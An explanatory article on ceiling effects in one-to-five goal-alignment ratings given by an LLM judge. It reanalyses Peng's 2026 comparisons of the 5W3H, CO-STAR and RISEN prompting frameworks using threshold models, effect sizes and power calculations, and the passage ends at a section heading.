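# Ceiling Effects on Five-Point Goal-Alignment Scores When Prompting Methods Are Compared

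## What does a goal-alignment score measure, and what is a ceiling effect?

A ceiling effect is a loss of information that occurs when many cases receive the highest score a scale allows. For example, if most of a class gets full marks on a spelling test, the teacher learns that those pupils can spell the words on the list, but not which of them spells best. The same problem occurs in research on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers who compare ways of writing requests to these systems often have another language model rate each answer from 1 to 5. If nearly every answer gets a 5, the methods have almost the same average score, whether or not they are equally good.

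### A plain request and a structured one

The text that a user gives to a language model is a prompt, and a prompting method is a recipe for writing it. Most people use no recipe and type a sentence. A structured prompting framework is a template that splits the request into named parts. One such framework, 5W3H, takes the journalist's five questions (what, why, who, when, where) and adds three that begin with "how". Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tests it on 60 tasks. (Peng works at the Chinese company whose platform writes 5W3H prompts, so the test is not a disinterested one.)

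The paper's worked example concerns electric cars. Written plainly, the request is a single line: analyze the competitive landscape of China's new energy vehicle market. In 5W3H it looks roughly like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| What | An analytical report on competition in China's new energy vehicle market |
| Why | To help decide whether to enter the market |
| Who | Written by a senior industry analyst for executives who know the car business |
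| When | Data from 2024 |
| Where | China only, for internal use |
| How to do it | Market shares and Porter's Five Forces, a standard checklist of competitive pressures |
| How much | 2,000 words, five sections, at least ten data points |
| How it should feel | Professional, driven by data, no investment advice |

Software then turns the completed template into a paragraph of ordinary instructions, which the model receives. Other frameworks divide the request into different fields. CO-STAR uses context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format, while RISEN uses role, instructions, steps, end goal and narrowing constraints. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) compares both with 5W3H in a later experiment, in which all three averaged above 4.9 out of 5.

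### How a judge arrives at the number

The judge is the person or model that assigns the ratings. In the 60-task study, it was the language model DeepSeek-V3. Three models answered each task using three versions of the prompt (plain, raw 5W3H data, and 5W3H in prose), producing 540 outputs. DeepSeek-V3 rated each output in a separate call and had no access to earlier ratings or to a label identifying the prompt version. In the later experiment, the judge received the original task and the first 8,000 characters of the output, and returned a score with reasons.

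Goal alignment, or GA, is a whole-number rating from 1 to 5 of how well an output serves what the user probably wanted. In paraphrase, Peng's rubric runs as follows:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Audience, purpose, depth and format all fit, and the user can put the output to use as it stands |
| 4 | The output meets the main goals but falls a little short in depth or detail |
| 3 | The output does the task but heads in the wrong direction, such as an essay for someone who needed help with a decision |
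| 2 | The output is generic, and the user would need three or more follow-up requests to make it usable |
| 1 | The output is irrelevant or misses the purpose altogether |

One task was to explain DNA to software engineers. The plain prompt produced a standard biology textbook passage, which scored 3. The 5W3H prompt, which named the audience, produced an analogy between DNA and computer code, which scored 5. Ratings of general quality could easily fail to show this difference, since the textbook passage may have been good as biology.

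GA has its own limits, though. The rubric's levels don't cover factual accuracy. For plain prompts, the judge must infer the user's most likely intent from context, so the score depends partly on the judge's guess. Peng had no gold intent, meaning a written statement of what the user wants, fixed before anyone builds a prompt. As Peng concedes, some of 5W3H's advantage may therefore come from making a fuller request rather than from communicating the same intent better.

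### Five ordered boxes

Strictly, GA is a single Likert-type item, although people often call any 1-to-5 rating a Likert scale. In the method that the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932, respondents rate a series of statements, and the researcher adds up the ratings to get one score per person, as *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of Likert Scales* explains. The Likert scale is that sum. With ten items rated from 1 to 5, the sum can take 41 values, from 10 to 50, while a GA rating can take only five.

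The distinction affects which statistics one may use. In *Assessing Preferences in Patients with Head and Neck Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, researchers developing a questionnaire for cancer patients treated answers to single questions as ordinal data, meaning that one can rank them but cannot measure the distance between them. They described those answers with medians and modes, and used means and standard deviations only after combining questions into a composite score.

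The GA rubric shows why the distances between scores are unknown. An output has to change direction to move from 3 to 4, and fill some minor gaps to move from 4 to 5. Nothing in the rubric makes these improvements the same size, yet an average counts each as one point. The borders between scores are also uncertain. Peng describes a plain prompt about a decision on penalties that produced a literary essay when the user needed a decision framework. This matches the rubric's example of a 3 almost word for word, but the reported score is 2.

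Methodologists disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Development of the SWB-HL*, a study of a well-being questionnaire for older adults with hearing loss, summarizes the dispute. Some researchers have shown that ordinary averages of five-point ratings work acceptably unless the responses are extremely skewed. Liddell and Kruschke compared averages with a threshold model, which treats each rating as a band on a hidden continuous scale, and found that the two can give considerably different means. The exception for extreme skew matters for GA because it covers a set of scores in which nine out of ten are 5s.

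The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommend five points for items that run from none of a quality to a lot of it, as GA does, and warn that scales with two or three points are less reliable. But they also require the points to cover the whole range of what is being measured, and GA may well not do so near the top.

### Headroom, top-score share and saturation

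The top-score share is the proportion of outputs that receive the maximum score. Headroom is the distance between a method's average score and the top of the scale, so a method that averages 4.9 out of 5 has headroom of 0.1. Resolution is the smallest difference in quality that a scale can detect. Saturation occurs when so many outputs receive the maximum score that the metric barely separates the methods.

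Every GA score below 5 is at least one point short of the maximum, so the fraction of outputs scoring below 5 cannot exceed the headroom (5 minus the average score). If the average is 4.9, for example, at least 90% of outputs scored 5.

In Peng's 60-task study, plain prompts averaged 4.344 and 5W3H prose averaged 4.606, with 180 outputs each. Both had a median of 5. The published means, standard deviations and counts of 3s fit only one set of scores for each method:

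| Method | 5s | 4s | 3s | Top-score share | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 103 | 36 | 41 | 57% | 0.656 |
| 5W3H in prose | 114 | 61 | 5 | 63% | 0.394 |

The summary figures are inconsistent with the score of 2 that the literary essay reportedly received. The methods have similar shares of top scores but differ in their scores of 3, 41 against 5. The comparison still works because the plain prompts failed often enough for the difference to show.

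In the same study, the judge also scored how well each output obeyed the constraints in its prompt. Plain prompts state no constraints, so there was nothing to disobey, and all 180 outputs from them got a 5. These scores could not go any higher and gave no information about the outputs.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation in benchmarks, the shared tests on which developers compare models. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which can come from noise or from a test that is too insensitive. By their measure, nearly half of 60 benchmarks showed saturation. They note that saturation on a valid test can mean that the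 models have mastered the task. A row of 5s for goal alignment might mean the same, but it would look identical if the methods differed in ways the scale cannot register.

### Steps too coarse, or a top too low

Suppose two prompting methods each produce ten outputs, and we could see each output's latent quality, the continuous quality behind the coarse score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge gives a 5 to any output at 80 or above and a 4 to any from 60 to 79. All the numbers are invented.

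| Task | Method A: latent quality | Method A: GA | Method B: latent quality | Method B: GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 83 | 5 | 97 | 5 |
| 3 | 82 | 5 | 93 | 5 |
| 4 | 84 | 5 | 96 | 5 |
| 5 | 80 | 5 | 98 | 5 |
| 6 | 85 | 5 | 94 | 5 |
| 7 | 82 | 5 | 92 | 5 |
| 8 | 81 | 5 | 96 | 5 |
| 9 | 83 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| 10 | 74 | 4 | 78 | 4 |
| Average | 81.5 | 4.9 | 93.4 | 4.9 |

Method B is better on every task, by almost twelve points on average, but both methods have a GA score of 4.9. Each must have received nine 5s and one 4, because ten whole-number ratings on a five-point scale can average 4.9 in no other way. More tasks of the same kind would let the average move in smaller steps and justify another decimal place, but they would not fix the problem, because an 81 and a 95 would both still count as 5.

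Two faults can produce ties like this, and people often confuse them. The first is coarse steps. In the example, a 61 and a 79 would both get a 4, although they are far apart. Coarseness can hide differences anywhere on a scale, including the middle, where there is no ceiling. The second is a low ceiling. The top category begins at 80, and all scores above that count as equal.

Fixing one fault may not fix the other. If the judge can give 4.5 to outputs between 70 and 79, both methods rise to 4.95 and remain tied. If the judge instead uses only whole numbers, but a 5 requires at least 90 and a 4 covers 60 to 89, Method A drops to 4.0 while Method B stays at 4.9. This change reveals the difference between the methods without adding steps to the original scale.

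Peng suggests that the three frameworks nearly tied because the scale has limited resolution at the high end, and proposes a finer-grained instrument. That explanation best fits a scale whose steps are too coarse, but the rubric gives at least as much reason to suspect that its maximum is too low. A 5 is labeled perfect alignment, which implies that no report could be better. However, the description under that label requires only fit and immediate usefulness, so a report that just meets this standard gets the same score as one that far exceeds it.

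### The 15% rule

Health researchers use a rule of thumb that a questionnaire has a ceiling effect if more than about 15% of respondents get the best possible score. The figure goes back to McHorney and Tarlov's 1995 paper, *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice*, which examined whether five general health surveys, built mostly for studying groups, were good enough for doctors to follow single patients. They proposed a set of standards, including one for ceiling effects. A survey exceeded that standard if no respondents got the top score, met it if 1% to 15% did, and failed it if more did. They set the 15% cutoff by definition rather than deriving it from data.

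McHorney and Tarlov worried that a patient who starts with a perfect score cannot show improvement, and that a survey that asks only about severe problems will rate someone with milder ones as healthy. None of the four surveys with published figures met the ceiling standard overall. On the SF-36, a widely used 36-question survey, the share of patients with the top score averaged 23% across its eight scales and reached 56% on one of them. McHorney and Tarlov also asked whether their standards were too high, since some common clinical tests have noticeable ceilings too.

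The rule is still used outside that setting. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a recent study of older Japanese patients with spinal fractures, applies it to a total score that runs from 18 to 126. The rule makes sense there because an even spread of patients over those 109 possible values would put fewer than 1% at the top, so 15% is an unusually high share. On a single five-point item, an even spread would put 20% at the top, so the rule would flag a scale that was working properly.

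*The Swedish RAND-36*, a validation of another 36-question health survey, deals with this by using a limit of 15% for scores that combine several questions and 50% for single questions. The 50% limit is the fairer comparison for GA. Both limits are conventions, but even by the looser one, the plain prompts (57%) and the 5W3H prompts (63%) in Peng's 60-task study had already reached the ceiling.

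## How did three prompting frameworks come to look equivalent?

In March 2026, Peng ran a larger experiment that added CO-STAR and RISEN, and all three frameworks averaged within a tenth of a point of the maximum score.

### Six ways to write the same request

The new experiment used 60 tasks, 20 each from travel, business and technical writing. Every task had six kinds of prompt in each of three languages, Chinese, English and Japanese. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced one output per prompt, for a total of 540 outputs for each kind of prompt and 3,240 altogether. DeepSeek-V3, which was not being tested, again served as the judge.

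| Prompt | Source of the text | Average GA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | A single short request | 4.463 |
| Raw 5W3H | The eight fields as computer-readable data | 4.141 |
| Manual 5W3H | Eight fields filled in by hand, in ordinary language | 4.683 |
| AI-expanded 5W3H | Eight fields written by a language model | 4.930 |
| CO-STAR | Written by the experimenters | 4.978 |
| RISEN | Written by the experimenters | 4.983 |

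The AI-expanded prompts came from software that Peng described in the first 5W3H study. The software puts the user's one-line request in the "what" field and has a language model, prompted to act as a professional business analyst and project manager, fill in the other seven. The user is supposed to check the draft. In the three-framework experiment, the model was Alibaba's Qwen-Max.

CO-STAR and RISEN come from outside Peng's work, and other researchers use them for different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Assessment* used a CO-STAR prompt to test language models on a Turkish-language medical licensing examination. The context cast the model as an expert physician, the objective was to answer multiple-choice questions, and the response format was a table of question numbers and letters. The prompt also specified a concise, neutral style for clinicians and trainees. *Leveraging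 large language models for automated depression screening* used RISEN to have models predict patients' questionnaire scores from interview transcripts. The prompt assigned the role of a screening assistant and broke the prediction into steps, such as first picking out the symptoms relevant to each question.

Unlike CO-STAR, RISEN has a field for steps, but it lacks CO-STAR's fields for tone and audience. These differences could plausibly matter for at least some of the 60 tasks, but any effect is barely visible in the average scores.

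### Is structure doing the work?

Peng concludes that structure itself improves goal alignment, whichever framework supplies it. Three templates with eight, six and five parts all reached nearly the same score, far above the plain request. Peng reasons that the templates must share whatever is helping, and that the shared feature is splitting a request into parts. Each completed part rules out some ways of misreading the request. Peng supports the claim of similarity with an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

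Peng warns that the five-point scale has limited resolution and calls its ceiling the study's primary limitation. Peng says the result shows that all three frameworks saturated the metric, which doesn't confirm that they are equal, and recommends a 1-to-100 scale or direct rankings of pairs.

That warning concerns the claim that the choice of framework makes no difference. The claim that structure is what helps has a separate problem, which a finer scale would not fix: two of the other conditions were structured too, and they did much worse. Raw 5W3H had the same eight parts and came last, below the plain request. Peng blames the format, which is reasonable, since a block of data is an odd thing to send to a chatbot. But manual 5W3H was in ordinary language, and its average of 4.683 is slightly closer to the plain request's than to that of AI-expanded 5W3H. In English it did worse than the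 plain request with every model:

| English prompts | Plain request | Manual 5W3H | AI-expanded 5W3H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.650 | 4.483 | 5.000 |
| GPT-4o | 4.400 | 4.317 | 4.933 |
| Gemini | 4.450 | 3.950 | 4.967 |

Across all languages, the two readable versions of 5W3H differ by 0.247, while AI-expanded 5W3H and RISEN differ by 0.053. So how someone filled in a template made nearly five times as much difference as the choice between those two templates, at least on a scale that had little room left to show the second difference.

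Perhaps the amount of useful detail matters more than its division into fields. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its six conditions used a long, detailed request written without a template. If such a request also averaged 4.95, the case that structure itself produces the high scores would be much weaker.

### Thirty-eight lost points

A method's lost points are the total by which its scores fall short of the maximum. Counting them makes it easier to see how little evidence supports the apparent precision of an average of 4.983.

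AI-expanded 5W3H averaged 0.070 below the maximum score of 5, which amounts to about 38 lost points over 540 outputs (0.070 × 540 = 37.8). The same calculation gives about 12 lost points for CO-STAR (0.022 × 540 = 11.9) and about 9 for RISEN (0.017 × 540 = 9.2). The plain requests lost about 290.

These figures are calculations from Peng's rounded means, not counts that Peng reported. GA scores are whole numbers, so the number of points lost must be whole too, and means rounded to three decimal places are precise enough to identify it.

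The AI-expanded 5W3H outputs lost 38 points in total, so at most 38 of them missed the top score and at least 93% received it. For CO-STAR and RISEN, the share with the top score is about 98%.

The same calculation works for each combination of model and language, with 60 outputs per framework in every row:

| Model and language | AI-expanded 5W3H | CO-STAR | RISEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
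| Claude, English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, Japanese | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, English | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini, Chinese | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini, English | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini, Japanese | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total lost points | 38 | 12 | 9 |

GPT-4o in Japanese accounts for 24 of the 38 points that 5W3H lost. Without that row, the three frameworks lost 14, 9 and 6 points over 480 outputs each, and their averages are about 4.971, 4.981 and 4.988. 5W3H is still last, but it trails RISEN by 8 points instead of 29.

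The ranking also changes across subsets of the data. In Chinese, 5W3H ranks first, having lost two points, while CO-STAR and RISEN lost three each. With Claude, CO-STAR ranks first and RISEN last. With Gemini, 5W3H and CO-STAR tie at seven lost points. On travel tasks, 5W3H lost about five points and CO-STAR about seven.

RISEN leads CO-STAR by three points overall. If the judge had given three more RISEN outputs a 4 instead of a 5, the two would have tied. The experiment produced only one output for each combination of task, language, model and prompt, so it can't show how often a second run would shift the totals by that much. It would be unwise to choose between CO-STAR and RISEN on this evidence.

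### GPT-4o in Japanese

Peng investigated the odd cell, in which GPT-4o averaged 4.600 in Japanese with AI-expanded 5W3H, compared with 4.950 for the plain request. The prompts were not obviously at fault, because the other two models lost few points on the same ones. GPT-4o also had a perfect average on travel tasks. All the lost points came from business tasks (11 points, for an average of 4.450) and technical tasks (13 points, for an average of 4.350). The judge's comments cited a lack of figures, visual elements and complete structure, all of which the prompts had explicitly requested.

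Peng's explanation is what the paper calls encoding overhead. A full 5W3H prompt places many demands on a model at once. If the task is hard and the model is not strong enough in that language, it fails to meet them all, and the output ends up worse than if the user had asked for less. Peng sets this out as an informal formula:

change in GA ≈ gain from structure − overhead

The overhead rises with the number of parts in the template and the complexity of the task, and falls as the model's capacity increases. Peng advises filling in fewer fields when a model performs poorly, since 5W3H requires only the "what". Peng also thinks CO-STAR and RISEN scored slightly higher because they have fewer parts to carry out, not because they express the user's intent better.

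The drop has some statistical support. On the business and technical tasks, GPT-4o's scores were significantly lower with 5W3H than with the plain request (p < 0.01) in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two scores for each task. But Peng singled out this cell because it looked unusual, and testing a cell chosen for that reason tends to overstate the evidence. The baseline averages are also slightly inconsistent. Peng gives the plain request an average of 4.950 on all 60 tasks, 4.950 on the 40 business and technical tasks, and 5.000 on the 20 travel tasks. These can't all be right, because the first average implies three lost points and the other two together imply only two.

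A bigger problem is that the explanation fits the neighboring cells poorly. GPT-4o averaged 4.917 in Japanese with manual 5W3H, which has the same eight parts, so the number of parts cannot have caused the loss, although the AI-written version's greater length or stricter demands might have. Gemini averaged only 3.700 with plain requests in Japanese, far below GPT-4o. If those scores reflect capacity, the overhead should have hurt Gemini more, but Gemini lost 5 points while GPT-4o lost 24.

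The outputs may also have been no worse than the others but judged against more requirements. An answer to a 5W3H prompt that asks for charts might get a 4 for leaving them out, while an equally good answer to a CO-STAR prompt that never mentions charts would lose no points for the same omission. Whether this happened depends on what the judge saw, which Peng leaves unclear. Peng describes the judge as receiving the original task, but the list of limitations refers to fuller specifications being available to the judge. Without a gold intent as a common standard, the scores alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

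### Who wrote the prompts

The prompts differed in writer and length as well as in their templates' fields. Qwen-Max produced the AI-expanded 5W3H prompts, while the experimenters wrote the CO-STAR and RISEN prompts by hand. The 5W3H prompts were also longer. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) gives a length of about 1,000 words for the same kind of expansion by a different model. If 5W3H is the best of the three templates but Qwen-Max is a worse writer than the experimenters, the two effects could cancel out and produce averages much like the ones observed.

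Peng worries about a bias in the other direction, because the experimenters did not regularly use CO-STAR or RISEN and people with more practice might have written better prompts. Any improvement would hardly have appeared in the scores, because CO-STAR had only 12 more points to gain and RISEN only 9.

Peng, who works for the company, has a further stake in the outcome as the creator of both the platform that generated the 5W3H prompts and the Prompt Protocol Specification (PPS), the format in which they are stored. Peng is also the paper's sole author, and designed the comparison of the frameworks, ran it and analyzed the results with no independent party involved. The paper discloses all of this.

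The scores don't look tilted toward 5W3H, which came third of the three, but Peng's interpretation favors it more. Peng treats CO-STAR and RISEN as subsets of 5W3H, so their high scores count in favor of the 5W3H approach, and attributes their small lead to having less to carry out. Two months later, *Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) used the experiment as one of four supports for a general account of how intent is lost between the user and the model. There, Peng describes structured intent as "outperforming" CO-STAR and RISEN on dimensions sensitive to fidelity, meaning how closely an output follows what the user specified. The GA averages don't support that description. In the next sentence, Peng says that the critical result is not one framework beating another, which is much closer to what the experiment found.

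### Has anyone repeated it?

No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment or re-analyzed its data. In May 2026, Peng wrote that all the data came from Peng's own research programme and that independent replication was still a goal. The prompts, outputs and scores are public, so the data could be re-analyzed without generating new outputs. *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026), a follow-up published that month, does not repeat the comparison of the three frameworks. It removed parts of 5W3H prompts one at a time and did not include CO-STAR or RISEN.

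The nearest thing to a second run is the earlier study that reported the 1,000-word prompts. It covered the first four kinds of prompt, again with 60 tasks in three languages and DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The models answering the prompts were DeepSeek-V3 itself, Qwen-Max and Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Peng reported these GA averages, each from 180 outputs:

| Prompt | Chinese | English | Japanese |
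|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.344 | 4.489 | 4.639 |
| Manual 5W3H | 4.606 | 4.228 | 4.439 |
| AI-expanded 5W3H | 4.494 | 4.233 | 4.389 |

In English and Japanese, the plain request scored higher than both versions of 5W3H, which counts against the idea that structure reliably improves goal alignment. But the scoring may have put 5W3H at a disadvantage, because the judge checked 5W3H outputs against the full specification and had to infer the user's intent for plain requests.

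In the earlier study, the AI-expanded prompts averaged about 4.37 across the three languages, which left headroom of 0.63, nine times as much as in the three-framework experiment. Peng cautions against comparing the results directly because different models answered the prompts and the expansions were written by DeepSeek-V3 in the earlier study but by Qwen-Max in the later one. Still, the earlier setup left plenty of room for another framework to score higher or lower than 5W3H. CO-STAR and RISEN were never tested under those conditions.

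Peng's three-framework paper also includes a survey of 50 people who tried 5W3H on their own tasks with the AI models they normally used. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average satisfaction was 3.16 with a plain request, 3.66 with the unedited AI-expanded prompt, and 4.04 after they had edited it. These ratings are well below the ceiling, but satisfaction is not the same as GA, and most participants used Chinese models that were not in the main experiment. Everyone tried the prompts in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The survey can't help rank the frameworks because nobody used CO-STAR or RISEN.

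Other templates have scored differently when their outputs were measured by similarity to a reference text. *Automatic extraction of SmPC document for IDMP data model construction* compared three templates, CARE, CIAEE and RISE, for extracting information from medicine documents for regulators. CARE, which includes examples in the prompt, did best and RISE did worst. Extraction is a narrower task than writing a market report, and it is easier to supply a reference text for it.

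## How can a real difference shrink to a few hundredths of a point?

A 1-to-5 scale compresses differences near its top, so the 0.048-point gap between AI-expanded 5W3H and CO-STAR in Peng's experiment may understate the real difference. A simple statistical model shows how strong this compression is.

### From quality to a score

In the threshold model, every output has a latent quality, which can be any number, and the judge compares that quality with four fixed cut-points. An output below all four gets a 1, and each cut-point it passes adds one point, up to 5. The cut-points don't have to be evenly spaced.

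Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain the model to psychologists with an American survey about government funding for stem-cell research. The four answers ran from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund". In the model, opinions vary continuously, and three cut-points divide them into the four answers. If opinions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the share of people who give an answer is the area under the curve between the cut-points on either side of it. Suppose the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-points around "probably not fund" are at −1 and 1. About 84% of the area under the curve lies below 1 and 16% below −1, so about 68% of people give that answer.

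Researchers have begun to use the same model for AI judges. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it to seven language models. Their formula gives the probability that a judge awards an output at least a certain score, which rises with the output's latent quality. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute used a closely related model for ratings from 1 to 10. They note that the latent scale's units are arbitrary and don't correspond directly to points on the rating scale. To interpret a latent difference in practice, one has to work out the scores it would produce.

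For a five-point scale, the average score that the model predicts is:

expected score = 1 + P(pass cut-point 1) + P(pass cut-point 2) + P(pass cut-point 3) + P(pass cut-point 4)

Every output scores at least 1. Each cut-point then raises the average score by the share of outputs that pass it. For example, a cut-point that half the outputs pass adds 0.5.

### The same improvement in two places

Suppose latent quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For simplicity, assume also that the judge makes no mistakes, so all the variation comes from the outputs. The share of outputs that pass a cut-point is then Φ(mean − cut-point), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

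The table shows the share of outputs that pass each cut-point when every output improves by half a standard deviation, starting from a latent mean of either 0 (the middle of the scale) or 3.0 (near the top).

| Cut-point | Mean 0 | Mean 0.5 | Gain | Mean 3.0 | Mean 3.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.044 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| −0.5 | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
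| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.191 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.044 |
| Expected score | 3.000 | 3.477 | 0.477 | 4.927 | 4.976 | 0.049 |

In the middle of the scale, the improvement raises the average from 3.00 to about 3.48. Near the top, it raises the average only from about 4.93 to 4.98. The outputs improved by the same amount in both cases, but the score gain is almost ten times smaller near the top.

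A score goes up only when an output crosses a cut-point. In the middle of the scale, many outputs are just below each of the four cut-points. At a latent mean of 3.0, about 933 outputs in every 1,000 have already passed the last cut-point, so further improvement can't raise their scores. Nearly all the gain comes from 44 outputs that move from slightly below the last cut-point to above it.

The two averages near the top are very close to those of AI-expanded 5W3H (4.930) and CO-STAR (4.978). Over 540 outputs, the model's scores would fall short of the maximum by a total of about 40 points at the lower average and 13 at the higher one, compared with 38 and 12 in Peng's data.

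### Why this is not an estimate of the true gap

The match with Peng's averages is no evidence that CO-STAR's outputs are half a standard deviation better. The latent means of 3.0 and 3.5 were a choice, and other choices fit just as well. Keep the lower-scoring method at a latent mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an average of 4.927. Here are three different versions of the higher-scoring method:

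| Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Expected score | Gap in score | Gap in latent mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.75 | 4.977 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 4.976 | 0.049 | 0.5 |
| 5.0 | 1.70 | 4.976 | 0.049 | 2.0 |

In the first version, the two methods are equally good on average, but one is more consistent. In the last, one method is far better on average but more erratic. The gap in average scores is about a twentieth of a point in every version. Scores below 4 would hardly help to tell the versions apart, because 540 outputs would include an average of only about 0.2, 0.7 and 2.2 such scores.

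A real difference can also disappear from the average scores entirely. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) examines what goes wrong when researchers treat ordered ratings as ordinary numbers. One of its figures shows two groups whose underlying means are quite different but whose average ratings are exactly equal.

The model also places all outputs on a single line from worse to better, which may not be appropriate for GA. GA combines several kinds of fit, so an excellent report written for the wrong audience could score lower than a mediocre one written for the right audience. Bürkner and Vuorre caution that assuming a single underlying variable does not suit every set of ordered categories.

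The hidden difference in the worked example has practical meaning only if outputs that earn a 5 can still differ in how well they serve the user. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, distinguish two reasons why scores pile up at one value. Someone who drinks no alcohol has a true score of zero, and a better questionnaire wouldn't change it. Someone who remembers every word on a short list may well have been able to remember more, so the maximum score may understate their memory. GA resembles the alcohol case if an output that earns a 5 already does everything the user wanted. For a market report, the memory test seems the better comparison, since two reports that both earn a 5 can differ a great deal in how much they help with a decision.

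### Why the spread shrinks too

Researchers often judge a difference by its effect size rather than by the raw gap. A common measure, Cohen's d, divides the gap between two averages by the typical standard deviation of the scores. A d of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. In the worked example, the true d is 0.5 everywhere, because every improvement is half a latent standard deviation. The d calculated from the scores is different:

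| Latent mean | Expected score | Raw gap | Standard deviations of scores | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 3.000 to 3.477 | 0.477 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 3.927 to 4.317 | 0.390 | 0.92 and 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 4.618 to 4.817 | 0.199 | 0.63 and 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 4.927 to 4.976 | 0.049 | 0.29 and 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | 4.994 to 4.999 | 0.005 | 0.08 and 0.04 | 0.08 |

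Between the first row and the fourth, the raw gap falls by a factof 9.7, but d falls only by a factor of 2.3. This is because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which also falls, typically from 1.00 to 0.23, as scores cluster near the top of the scale.

The spread shrinks near the top of the scale because almost every output gets a 5, and the only variation comes from the few that don't. But the spread shrinks more slowly than the gap. Suppose every output gets either a 5 or a 4, and a fraction p get a 4. The headroom is then p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is close to √p when p is small. If p falls from 0.10 to 0.001, the headroom becomes a hundred times smaller, but the standard deviation becomes only about ten times smaller. The gap between two methods can't exceed the headroom of the lower-scoring one, so it has to shrink at the faster rate. This is why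 d falls, but by much less than the raw gap.

*Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) includes this behavior in its formal definition of a ceiling effect. As the underlying quantity grows, the average score approaches the maximum, equal increases in the quantity raise the average less and less, and the variance falls toward zero. The threshold model meets all three conditions.

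Capping a set of scores is a simpler example of the same distortion. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a study of how mental test scores vary with age, took simulated scores and changed every value above 33 to 33. The averages came out too low, and the variances were even more distorted. Variance measures distance from the average, so the cap distorts it through both the scores and the average.

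A small standard deviation near the top of the scale therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method works equally well on every task, or that raters agree about it. Ratings of how concrete or abstract words are vary least at the two ends of the scale. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* that this may reflect floor and ceiling effects rather than agreement, and that words with the same maximum average may still differ in ways the scale can't detect.

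### How many more outputs it takes

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a comparison of two independent groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of outputs needed per method is approximately:

outputs per method ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Because d is squared, the required number grows quickly as d falls. If researchers could measure latent quality directly, d would be 0.5, and they would need about 63 outputs per method. With five-point scores, they need about 69 in the middle of the scale and about 350 near the top, where the latent mean moves from 3.0 to 3.5. For a move from 4.0 to 4.5, the formula gives an estimate of about 2,550, although the formula is only a rough guide when so few scores differ from 5.

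Methods can tie because the scale is coarse or because its ceiling is low. Dividing quality into five steps raises the number of outputs required only from 63 to 69, but the low ceiling then raises it to 350. At least in this example, having only five scores does little harm as long as the outputs are spread across them.

The loss of power matters most when researchers divide their data into smaller groups. Peng's results for one model in one language rest on 60 outputs per framework. With that many, a test would detect the half-standard-deviation improvement about 74% of the time in the middle of the scale but only about 21% of the time near the top, so a researcher who found no significant difference there would learn very little.

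With all 540 outputs per method, power near the top would be about 94%, so a gap of 0.049 can be detectable even though it looks negligible. But that figure assumes the outputs are independent, and Peng's came from 60 tasks, each repeated across three languages and three models. A task that's easy in English is probably easy in Japanese too, so the repeats add less information than new tasks would. However, every framework received the same tasks, so comparing scores task by task removes some of the variation between easy and hard tasks, which can reduce the number of outputs needed. The worked example doesn't show which effect is larger.

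### What simulations of lost power have found

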